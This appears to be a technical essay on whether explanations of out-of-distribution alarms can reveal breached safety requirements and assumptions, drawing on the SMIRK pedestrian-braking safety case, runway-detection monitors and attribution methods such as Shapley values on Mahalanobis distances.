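# Explaining out-of-distribution alarms to detect breached safety requirements and assumptions at runtime

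## What an OOD alarm leaves unsaid about safety

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that would be unlikely under the distribution from which a machine-learned system's training data came. An OOD detector scores how familiar an input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers want these detectors in cars, robots and aircraft because a neural network produces an answer for every input, however odd, and its confidence score is a poor guide to whether the answer can be trusted. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these, a network assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

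Safety engineers accept a system for stated purposes and under stated conditions. They need to know when one of those conditions no longer holds, which is more specific than knowing that an input is unusual. An OOD alarm means only that a score exceeded a threshold. One proposal is to explain why the detector flagged the input instead of accepting it, and to use that explanation to identify the failed condition.

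### A pedestrian detector and the conditions behind it

For example, a car might have a forward-facing camera and a neural network that finds pedestrians in the camera's images. When the network finds a pedestrian in the car's path, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. The network is a learned component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour developers fitted to data. For the car to be acceptably safe, the network must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres. This is the network's only safety requirement.

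The engineers who accepted the car also took three things as true:

- visibility is at least 100 metres;
- the camera points at the angle from which the training images were taken;
- the pedestrians the car meets are of the kinds that the training data covered.

Assumptions are statements about the world, the sensors or other components that must be true for the safety argument to hold. A breach occurs when a requirement is not met or an assumption is false while the car is operating.

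The example is a simplified relative of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, which shows where a component's requirement comes from. The whole system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop identified two ways it can fail. It can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. Both can kill, but the driver may still brake for a missed pedestrian and has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

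The team then turned each hazard into a requirement on the learned component. Under the "if" half of the system requirement, the component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and under the "only if" half, it must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. SMIRK uses an OOD detector to meet this second requirement. The team also set numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Limits like this apply to a rate over many images, so a single missed frame does not breach them.

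Assumptions are harder to find because they are spread across several documents, often under other names. Some belong to the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed and assured the system. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: rural single-lane roads, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. In their review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that we cannot assume the safety guarantees hold once a system leaves this domain.

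The camera angle and the kinds of pedestrian appear elsewhere in the SMIRK documents, as requirements on the training data. The images must come from a sensor position representative of the one on the car, and they must include every type of pedestrian expected in the domain. At runtime, these requirements become assumptions that the camera hasn't moved and that the pedestrians it encounters are of the expected types. Many projects lack even these written requirements. Cheng and colleagues observe that developers of complex autonomous systems often specify the operational design domain incompletely and leave the collected data to define it.

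### The case for accepting the car

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Its claims are statements the developers want others to accept. The argument breaks each broad claim into narrower ones and explains why they are enough to support it. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the narrowest claims. The context specifies the system, version and conditions of use that the claims cover.

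The top claim in SMIRK's safety argument is that the pedestrian-recognition component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within the operational design domain. The context for this claim is the system description, the domain and the component description. The argument has two parts, covering how the team developed the component and how it behaves once installed. Much of the development evidence comes from tests on 208,884 images, run by engineers who had not helped build the model. The second part includes a claim that the component keeps satisfying its requirements throughout operation, which rests partly on a claim that the system monitors its inputs and outputs well enough.

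In the running example, the claim is that the component detects pedestrians within 50 metres, the evidence is a miss rate measured on test images, and the context includes the three assumptions. If fog reduces visibility to 60 metres, the component may still detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, so the fog doesn't show that the claim is false. But the test images were taken in clear weather, so the measured miss rate is no longer evidence of how well the component detects pedestrians in the current conditions.

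The car cannot check the requirement directly as it drives. Cheng and colleagues note that the truth about whether an object is present is unavailable at run time, so a monitor cannot compare the network's output with it, and a missed pedestrian triggers no error message. The remaining checks are indirect and rely on a second sensor, physical plausibility, consistency from frame to frame, or the behaviour of the network itself. An OOD detector is one such check.

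### A score and a threshold

Write *x* for an input image and S(*x*) for its score, with high values meaning unfamiliar. The detector raises an alarm when S(*x*) exceeds a threshold θ. There are many ways to build S. Borg and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. Because it has practised only on training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the *n* pixels of the image and the pixels of its reconstruction *x̂*:

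S(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

SMIRK's threshold is 0.004. To show the arithmetic, the example below applies that threshold to invented errors for an image of four pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1.

| Image | Error at each pixel | S(*x*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clear day | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.0009 | accepted |
| Fog | 0.07, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.0049 | alarm |
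| Knocked camera | 0.099, 0.099, 0, 0 | 0.0049 | alarm |
| Unfamiliar pedestrian | 0.14, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0049 | alarm |

Fog increases the reconstruction error slightly across the whole image, the tilted view increases it on one side, and the strange figure increases it sharply in one spot. Averaging the error over all pixels removes these differences. Some detectors don't average over pixels, but any detector that compares a single score with a threshold discards similar information.

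A detector can make two errors. It can accept an unfamiliar input (a missed alarm) or flag a familiar one (a false alarm), and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify a detector by measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of correct ones, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For safety-critical uses, they prioritize keeping missed alarms rare. They also warn that too many false alarms make the system too slow and reduce the operator's trust.

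On SMIRK's independent test images, adding the OOD detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. That is about eighteen times as many misses, though the component still met the requirement, which allowed 7%.

### One alarm, three repairs

In the running example, the same alarm can result from fog, a knocked camera or an unfamiliar pedestrian, and each calls for a different response. In fog, the car should slow down or hand over to the driver until the air clears, and nothing needs repair. If the camera has been knocked, every later image is suspect, even in perfect weather, and the car needs to go to a workshop. For an unfamiliar pedestrian, the car should brake, and the lasting remedy is to collect images of such people and retrain the network.

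Hodge and colleagues list several causes of OOD alarms, including more fog than the designers anticipated, a changed camera angle, and objects that were too rare or too dangerous to collect data on. They add that different alerts may need different responses, such as calling a human operator or continuing at reduced performance. For example, a blurred road sign may need different handling from a sign of a type never seen before. They also note that if the environment changes lastingly, developers may have to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

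Whenever the OOD detector flags an object, SMIRK discards the detection, does not brake, and continues to ignore the object regardless of what later frames contain. This is the right response to a traffic cone, but the test images also included one adult male construction worker, and the training data contained no construction workers. The component missed him in 54 images without the OOD detector and in 2,600 with it. This increase accounts for more than nine-tenths of all the misses that the detector added. In these additional cases, the network had detected the man, but SMIRK discarded the detection because of the alarm. The car braked in all 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, some of which included this same figure, so the harm appears only in the image-by-image results. If SMIRK had been able to distinguish an unfamiliar person from something that is not a person, it could have kept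 the detection and logged a gap in the data.

The design of a detector can narrow the possible causes of an alarm somewhat. Borg and colleagues first scored the whole camera image, which gave promising results for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. Unfamiliar objects barely changed the score because the background dominated it. The team then scored only the patch around each detected object, which worked much better for objects. An alarm from a whole-image score therefore suggests a change in the surroundings, while one from a patch score suggests that the cause is the object in the patch. These are only hints, because a whole-image alarm doesn't distinguish nightfall from fog, and fog can also affect the patch score.

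The time available to explain an alarm also depends on who uses the explanation. A car that chooses for itself between slowing down and braking needs the explanation within a few frames, because at 70 km/h it travels nearly two metres between frames taken ten times a second. Engineers who review alarms after the journey can wait hours for a better explanation.

### The proposal in five premises

Hodge and colleagues state in section 6.7 of their October 2025 review that explanations of OOD monitoring can provide evidence for safety assurance, including by detecting when safety requirements and assumptions are violated. They make this point in one sentence, with two references and no worked example.

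For an explained alarm to reveal a breach, five things have to be true. Fog serves as the illustration.

1. The assurance case lists the conditions it depends on. Visibility of at least 100 metres is on the list.
2. Departures from those conditions trigger the detector. Fog that cuts visibility to 60 metres pushes S(*x*) over the threshold.
3. The explanation reports why the detector triggered. It traces the high score to a loss of contrast across the whole image.
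4. That reason can be translated into a listed condition. The loss of contrast means visibility below 100 metres, and not dusk or a dirty lens.
5. The condition matters to a claim in the case. With visibility below 100 metres, the evidence no longer supports the claim that the component detects pedestrians within 50 metres.

The conclusion needs all five, and the work on SMIRK and on runtime monitoring gives reasons to doubt that they hold automatically. If the data set is the only definition of the operational design domain, there is no list of operating conditions for an explanation to cite. The whole-image score that Borg and colleagues abandoned would often have raised no alarm for an unfamiliar object, leaving nothing to explain. The absence of an alarm from such a detector is therefore not evidence that the assumption about pedestrians holds.

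Not every listed condition is relevant to every claim. SMIRK's operational design domain specifies clear lane markings, so a road with worn markings lies outside it, and a detector might well flag the image. An explanation that pointed to the markings would correctly name a listed condition, but engineers would still have to work out whether worn markings affect pedestrian detection.

The premises also need different kinds of support. Engineers can establish the list of conditions, and its links to the claims, by writing the assurance case carefully. They have to test each condition, such as fog or a tilted camera, separately to see whether it changes the detector's score. Whether the explanation gives the detector's actual reason, and whether that reason identifies only one condition, depends on how the explanation is computed.

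## Why unfamiliar inputs, false assumptions and failed requirements differ

Unfamiliar inputs, false assumptions and failed requirements often occur separately, which complicates the proposal. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends only on the input and the training data. An assumption is false when the world, a sensor or another component differs from its description in the assurance case. A requirement fails when the component doesn't produce the output required in the car's actual situation. In the running example, missing one pedestrian within 50 metres is enough to fail the requirement.

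Each event can occur without the others:

| Situation | Unfamiliar input | False assumption | Failed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflowers fill the roadside, and the network detects the pedestrian | yes | no | no |
| A knock turns the camera by one degree, which barely changes the image, and the network detects the pedestrian | no | yes | no |
| On a clear day, the network misses an ordinary pedestrian 40 metres ahead | no | no | yes |

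If engineers allowed the camera a tolerance of two degrees, images taken at 1.9 and 2.1 degrees would look almost identical, although only the second would exceed the limit. An assumption can also be false at a time when the system doesn't depend on it. This may happen with an underwater vehicle that needs some assumptions only during part of a mission.

### Inside and outside the operational design domain

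Hodge and colleagues represent these differences as regions. W is everything the system could encounter. C is the operational design domain, which lies inside W. M is the part of C that the model has learned. M contains gaps, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or training.

The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for a car developed for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. Developers may also choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a model that never learned one particular sign, which then lies in B.

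Hodge and colleagues count the rare sign and the unlearned sign as OOD with respect to the model, a broader use of the term than "unlikely under the training distribution". The unlearned sign might appear in thousands of training images, and a detector that compares inputs with the training data would then accept it. Of the three signs, only the Chinese sign takes the car outside its stated conditions of use.

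### The black ceiling and other hard cases

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of a harmless unfamiliar input. A ground robot avoids collisions using camera images and a model trained in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, a detector that models the appearance of images would raise an alarm immediately, although the ceiling's colour has no effect on collisions.

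McAllister and colleagues address this by measuring uncertainty about the collision instead of how unfamiliar the image is. One network compresses the unfamiliar image into a few numbers, samples several plausible versions of those numbers, and generates a familiar-looking image from each. A second network then predicts whether the robot will collide in each generated image. For an irrelevant change, such as a different ceiling, the generated images differed in colour but led to the same collision predictions. For an unfamiliar obstacle, the predictions should disagree. The researchers found that reconstruction error, the kind of score SMIRK uses, tended to give a poor trade-off between safety and autonomy. Their method assumes that unfamiliar and familiar images share the same underlying factors, such as the positions of obstacles, and it comes with no guarantee.

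It is hard to guess which changes are harmless. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated robot arm learned from images to push an object. Its success rate fell only from 78% to 73% when the object was changed from black to red, but it fell to zero when the table was changed from white to yellow, perhaps because the table fills so much of the image. The bottle-grasping robot in *SEVO* (2026) had trouble on floors brighter than any in its training data, but a new policy trained on 80 recordings from a white-floored laboratory grasped successfully there.

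Conversely, a dangerous change may be hard to notice. *HABIT* (2026) tested robots that work beside people. New clothing and body shapes reduced performance only modestly. Both collisions happened when two people moved at the same time, but the training data had always paired one person with one robot. A detector that scored single images for unusual clothing would have flagged the new clothes rather than the simultaneous movement.

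A model can also fail on familiar inputs, even those it was trained on. One of the networks in Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, none of which a detector should flag as unfamiliar.

A foreign traffic sign can involve an unfamiliar input, a false assumption and a failed requirement. McAllister and colleagues describe a vehicle that takes a foreign sign to mean "go" when it means "stop". The vehicle is outside its intended region, and its sign detector has given a dangerous answer. Whether an alarm sounds depends on the sign's appearance. Hodge and colleagues note that objects with different meanings can have similar shapes and textures, so a foreign sign that resembles a European one may seem familiar and raise no alarm.

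They also mention a software module that assumes temperatures are in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Suppose the system sends 28 for 28 °F (about −2 °C). The module reads it as 28 °C, a warm day, and a car that relies on the module ignores the risk of ice. The assumption about units is false, but 28 °C is an ordinary temperature, so it raises no alarm. If the system sends 68 on a mild day, the module reads it as 68 °C, which a detector would probably flag. The fault is therefore easier to detect when there is no danger of ice. A detector that also received camera images might flag snow on a supposedly warm day.

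### Covariate, label and concept shift

The cases so far concern single inputs. A distribution shift is a change in how often inputs and correct answers occur. Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct answer, and *p* for a probability distribution. Hodge and colleagues define three kinds:

- In a covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) does not. A model trained on daytime images runs at night, where the images are darker but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
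- In a label shift, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x*|*y*) does not. Near a school, more images contain pedestrians, but the pedestrians look the same as elsewhere.
- In a concept shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes but *p*(*x*) does not. The images are the same as before, but some of the correct answers are different.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class. This fits the formula awkwardly because a class absent from training has no *p*(*x*|*y*) to preserve. They list the temperature fault as a possible cause of covariate shift, but if *x* is the number the module receives, the fault also changes *p*(*y*|*x*), because a reading of 28 used to come from a warm road and now comes from an icy one.

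Concept shift sets a hard limit on any detector that uses only the input. Such a detector raises an alarm when S(*x*) exceeds θ, so the probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* with S(*x*) > θ.

The correct answer *y* does not appear in this expression. In a pure concept shift, *p*(*x*) stays the same, so the alarm rate does too, and each image gets the score it would have got before. Collecting more images doesn't help, because they come from the same distribution as the old ones.

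Suppose annotators labelled people on electric scooters as vehicles, and the car's operator later decides that the car must treat them as pedestrians. Scooter riders appear in 2% of images both before and after the decision, so the correct answer changes for 2% of images, but the detector flags the same 1% as before. The training labels no longer match the requirement, and the network fails the requirement whenever it misses a rider within 50 metres.

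Explaining the alarms cannot reveal this change. An explanation computed from the image, the network and the detector is also a function of *x*, so the same explanations appear at the same rates as before. Monitoring the network's internal activations or outputs does not help either, because the network computes them from *x* too. The operator needs other information, such as newly labelled images or a notice that the rule has changed.

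### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

If unfamiliarity and error are different, it matters which of them a monitor is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's job is to reject wrong predictions. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs for which its answer equals the correct answer Ω(*x*):

D*f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. The definition depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes. It also avoids drawing an arbitrary line between in-distribution and OOD inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened images step by step, one network's accuracy had dropped by about 13% at the second step, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. The images alone don't determine whether that step counts as OOD.

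They then asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They paired each of three common image collections with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained images altered by brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, changed slightly to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate the perfect detector. Even for new classes, where the network cannot be right, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

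The 7% depends on the share of OOD images in the test set, and that share may be far smaller on the road. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. A perfect OOD detector misses about 5% of the errors if half the images are unfamiliar, but about 83% if only 1% are, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the measure used. The monitor Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not stand out at detecting OOD images.

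Catching errors on familiar inputs is difficult even for monitors designed to do it. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that learns a network's usual activations for each class. They set it to accept 90% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly. The monitor then flagged 49.9% of the familiar images that the network misclassified when the images were German traffic signs, but only 21.7% when they were everyday objects and animals. Flagging 10% of images at random would have caught 10% of the errors.

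For a moving system, an alarm also has to come early enough. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and error to pick up a box and move it to a target. They changed the task in five ways and ran each version 100 times. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

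| Condition | Successful runs | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box already moving | 44 | 68 |

All 500 changed runs gave the arm unfamiliar inputs, but 302 of them had no dangerous fall. With the heavy box, at least 12 runs counted as both successful and dangerous because the arm dropped the box and then delivered it.

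Haider and colleagues tested three OOD detectors. One compared each state of the arm and box with states from training, one predicted the next several states, and one modelled how each action changes the state. They looked good by the usual measure, which is the chance that a time step from a changed run scores as more unfamiliar than one from a normal run. That chance averaged about 90%.

The team then replayed every dangerous run to find the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the fall. Stopping could have prevented 151 of the 198 falls, but it had to come an average of 10 to 20 time steps before the fall, depending on the change. Judged by whether they raised an alarm before that last moment, the detectors had average true-positive rates of only 52% to 65%. Their false-positive rates were 81% to 85%. A correct explanation such as "the box is larger than in training"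 would not have helped the arm if it arrived after the fall, nor would it have separated the dangerous runs from the harmless ones.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give each kind of problem its own monitor. They apply the monitors to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude meet the stated operating conditions. An OOD monitor checks whether four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, lie within their usual range in the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether the network's internal activations resemble those seen when it detects the runway correctly.

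They put every detector that uses the network's activations or outputs in the out-of-model-scope group, including many that other researchers call OOD detectors. An anomaly in the activations may come from a strange input or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one, and the anomaly doesn't show which. An explanation of unusual activations may therefore describe the network rather than the world.

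In the diagram of their framework, Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the operational design domain, but real training data can fall outside it. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in their data set met the position and attitude limits, so they removed the rest before training. Otherwise, images from outside the domain would have counted as familiar.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Even a box drawn too loosely around the runway counted as an error. The first two columns below are percentages of all the test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

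| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

On these images, the network was wrong 21% of the time when the OOD monitor raised an alarm. That is barely more than its overall error rate, so the alarms were almost no help in identifying the network's errors. The monitor was deliberately simple, and a better one might help more.

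The results were very different when the team added artificial fog, which the aircraft's operational design domain excludes. The monitor of operating conditions had no weather data, so it could not check for fog. In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor rejected about 95% of images and caught nearly all of the network's errors, but the network's output was correct on about 70% of the rejected images. The alarms on those images were false warnings of a wrong output, but they were correct warnings that the aircraft had left its operational design domain.

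### Why an alarm can be right when nothing goes wrong

The fog result supports the main defence of OOD detection. Hodge and colleagues agree that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, but they argue that the safety case covers only the intended domain, however well the system performs outside it. On this view, the alarm signals that the safety evidence no longer applies, and the car should respond before an error occurs.

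Judging monitors only by the errors they catch can also mislead, because engineers can count those errors only on images whose correct answers they know. A monitor that catches errors well in testing may not do so under other conditions. The out-of-model-scope monitor on the landing aircraft caught about a fifth of the network's errors on ordinary images but only 6% under the heaviest image noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all the errors under that noise. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest.

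The defence works well for fog, which the domain excludes, but is less convincing for the black ceiling. If the robot's domain is "indoor corridors", a black ceiling lies inside it and no stated condition has failed. A defender could reply, seemingly correctly, that every safety case based on test data also assumes that operating inputs resemble the test data, and that the black ceiling makes this assumption false. But this assumption is so general that almost any correct OOD alarm would signal a breach of it. Engineers would learn that their evidence may not apply, but not which condition to restore or whether the breach matters to a claim.

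The OOD monitor also rejected about 19% of the ordinary images on which the network was right, and all three monitors together rejected about 39%. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with these monitors would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### What an unexplained alarm can show

The landing figures give a rough idea of how much an alarm raises the probability of a particular condition. The OOD monitor flagged 19% of ordinary images and 95% of those in heavy fog. If heavy fog affects 1% of images, then out of 10,000 images, the 100 foggy ones produce about 95 alarms and the other 9,900 produce about 1,900. An alarm therefore raises the probability of heavy fog from 1% to about 5%. The lightest fog triggered the monitor on 40% of images, so if it were equally common, an alarm would raise its probability only to about 2%. A long unbroken run of alarms would be stronger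 evidence than a single one.

The monitor missed only about one foggy image in twenty, so the absence of an alarm is good evidence against heavy fog. On ordinary test images, though, the network was no more likely to be right when there was no alarm. It was wrong on 20% of the images that the OOD monitor accepted, the same as its overall error rate.

An unexplained alarm therefore justifies caution, but it is weak evidence of any particular cause. To identify fog as the failed condition, an explanation would have to distinguish the 95 alarms raised in fog from the 1,890 raised without it.

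## Explaining an alarm by image regions, similar examples and counterfactuals

To identify a failed condition, engineers need an explanation of the alarm itself. Most well-known explanation tools explain a network's prediction instead.

### The prediction, the alarm and the shift

Suppose the car's network detects a pedestrian in fog, and the OOD detector flags the same image. An engineer could ask why the network reported a pedestrian, why the detector raised an alarm, or why alarms have become more common this month. The prediction depends on the network, the alarm depends on S(*x*) and θ, and the monthly alarm rate depends on the whole distribution of images.

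An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *GAIA* (2023), a paper on OOD detection, notes that most attribution algorithms use gradients to measure each feature's contribution to the model's prediction. A gradient measures how much the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. In the foggy image, such a method might highlight the pedestrian's legs because the network recognised her by them, although the alarm came from the pale background. Clearing the fog would end the alarm without changing the prediction, but erasing the legs might not end it.

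To explain an alarm, the engineer needs an attribution of the OOD score S(*x*), not of the prediction. In SMIRK, an autoencoder separate from the pedestrian detector computes the OOD score, so an attribution of the detector's prediction uses none of the values that produced the alarm. Other OOD detectors compute their scores from the classifier's own activations, but the OOD score and the score for "pedestrian" are still different functions of those activations.

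A shift across many images needs its own explanation. If every image loses a little contrast, perhaps none of them crosses the threshold, and there is no alarm to explain. A single strange image can also raise an alarm when the distribution hasn't changed.

### Dividing the score among features

Some scores are easy to divide among pixels. In SMIRK's score, each pixel contributes its own squared error, divided by *n*. A map of these contributions would distinguish the fog, the knocked camera and the unfamiliar pedestrian in the earlier four-pixel example. The map can still mislead, because the autoencoder rebuilds each pixel from the whole image, so a large error in one place may come from something odd elsewhere.

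The squared Mahalanobis distance is a common OOD score that is harder to divide. It measures how far an input's features lie from their training averages, allowing for how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Write μ*ⱼ* for the average of feature *j* and ω*ⱼₖ* for the entries of the inverse covariance matrix:

MD²(*x*) = Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* (*xⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*)(*xₖ* − μ*ₖ*) ω*ⱼₖ*

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, divide this score with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Start with every feature at its training average, where the score is zero. Change the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each change adds to the score. The additions depend on the order, so average them over all possible orders. For this score, the average simplifies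 to

φ*ₖ* = (*xₖ* − μ*ₖ*) Σ*ⱼ* (*xⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*) ω*ⱼₖ*

so a computer doesn't have to try every order. The contributions add up to the whole score, a property that *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) also states for this division.

In an invented example, a detector measures the brightness, contrast and horizon height of each image, in standard deviations from the training average. In the training images, brightness and contrast have a correlation of 0.5, because sunny scenes are bright and have hard shadows. Horizon height is unrelated to either. ω is therefore 4/3 for brightness with itself and for contrast with itself, −2/3 for brightness with contrast, and 1 for horizon height with itself. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 10.

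| Image | Brightness | Contrast | Horizon | Contributions (brightness, contrast, horizon) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | +1.5 | −3 | 0 | 6, 15, 0 | 21 |
| Dusk | −4.5 | −3 | 0 | 18, 3, 0 | 21 |
| Knocked camera | 0 | +0.75 | +4.5 | 0, 0.75, 20.25 | 21 |

In the foggy image, changing brightness first adds 3 to the score, and then changing contrast adds 18. In the opposite order, contrast adds 12 and brightness adds 9. Averaged over the two orders, brightness adds 6 and contrast adds 15.

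Contrast is equally low in fog and at dusk, but it contributes more to the score in fog. Dark images usually have low contrast and bright images high contrast, so low contrast contributes only 3 at dusk but is much more surprising in a bright fog. An engineer could use these contributions to distinguish fog from dusk, and the knocked camera from both, though a misted lens might produce the same figures as fog. An unfamiliar pedestrian in an ordinary scene would score close to zero on all three features and raise no alarm.

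This example works because the features have names. The OOD monitor on the landing aircraft used simple image properties of this kind, but most detectors apply the Mahalanobis distance to a network's activations. An engineer learns almost nothing from "Activation 212 contributed 15" unless someone has worked out what activation 212 responds to. Concept-based explanation aims to work this out.

Contributions can also be split between a cause and its effects. Fog lowers contrast, and low contrast leaves fewer sharp edges, so a detector that measures contrast and sharp edges would attribute the alarm to both. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) instead treats the variables as nodes in a graph and attributes the outlier to the random disturbances that enter the graph. Most of the outlier should then be attributed to the disturbance to contrast, if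 the graph correctly describes how the variables affect each other.

When a score has no convenient formula, engineers can remove part of the input and recompute the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) does this for text by scoring an article with and without each sentence. In one news article that contained tweets with emojis, removing the tweets lowered the OOD score and removing sentences from the main text raised it.

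The equivalent for an image is to cover a patch, but a grey square is unlike anything in the training images. Covering an unfamiliar pedestrian might therefore raise the score and make her seem the most familiar part of the picture. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes the same problem for classifiers, where the result of removing features can depend on arbitrary factors such as the random seed used in training.

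### Maps of unfamiliar regions

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2023), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second network to draw a map of what is unfamiliar in an image. They leave the original classifier unchanged. For training, they need familiar images and a collection of OOD images, and they give the second network a target map for each:

1. For a familiar image, the target is zero everywhere.
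2. For an OOD image, they take the class that the classifier predicts and find the training image of that class with the most similar activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer.
3. They scale both images to the same range and subtract one from the other. The difference is the target map.

The second network learns to produce these maps from the classifier's activations and predicted class. At runtime, it generates the map without looking up a training image. The OOD score is the map's average strength over all pixels, and the detector raises an alarm when this score is high enough.

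Hornauer and Belagiannis compared their detector with five others, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, using classifiers trained on three collections of small photographs. Their measures included AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, and the share of unfamiliar images it misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. With one classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their detector's AUROC was 96.5%, against 92.3% for the best alternative, and missed alarms fell from 36.5% to 15.4%. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC was about the same as the best alternative's, and it still missed 54.7% of unfamiliar images.

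In the test closest to fog, Hornauer and Belagiannis changed the brightness and contrast of familiar images. More of the map lit up as the changes grew. In a strongly brightened picture of a horse, the map still marked the head as familiar and most other pixels as unfamiliar. In fog, the car's engineer would probably see a map lit up almost everywhere, which suggests a change to the whole scene. A knocked camera might produce a similar map because it moves every edge in the picture. For an unfamiliar pedestrian, the engineer would hope to see only the figure lit up, but the method works only for classifiers that give each image one label. Hornauer and Belagiannis leave object detectors to future work.

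They also didn't measure whether the maps mark the right places. The targets include harmless differences. If the nearest training image shows a pedestrian in front of a hedge and the new image shows one in front of a wall, the target marks the wall as unfamiliar, even if the training data contain plenty of walls.

An unfamiliar region can also stay dark. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Among unfamiliar marks that were hard to detect, most methods did worse on those that didn't resemble the part of the image the classifier relies on. With a classifier of red skin lesions, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink on the skin than for black ink. A score with this bias could barely respond to an unfamiliar object that looks nothing like a pedestrian, and a map derived from the score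 would then leave the object dark.

### Comparison with stored images

An engineer can also compare the flagged image with the most similar image from training. *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector built around this comparison. It keeps a small set of training images, chosen so that every other training image is close to one of them. The distance between two images depends on their brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.

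The detector uses the nearest stored images to estimate how densely the training data surround a new frame, and it flags the frame if the density is too low. It raises an alarm only when enough recent frames are flagged, such as 5 of the last 10, so that one odd frame does not trigger it. The explanation consists of the nearest stored image and a copy of the new frame with the most dissimilar pixels painted red. If those pixels are scattered over the frame, the system raises the alarm without an explanation.

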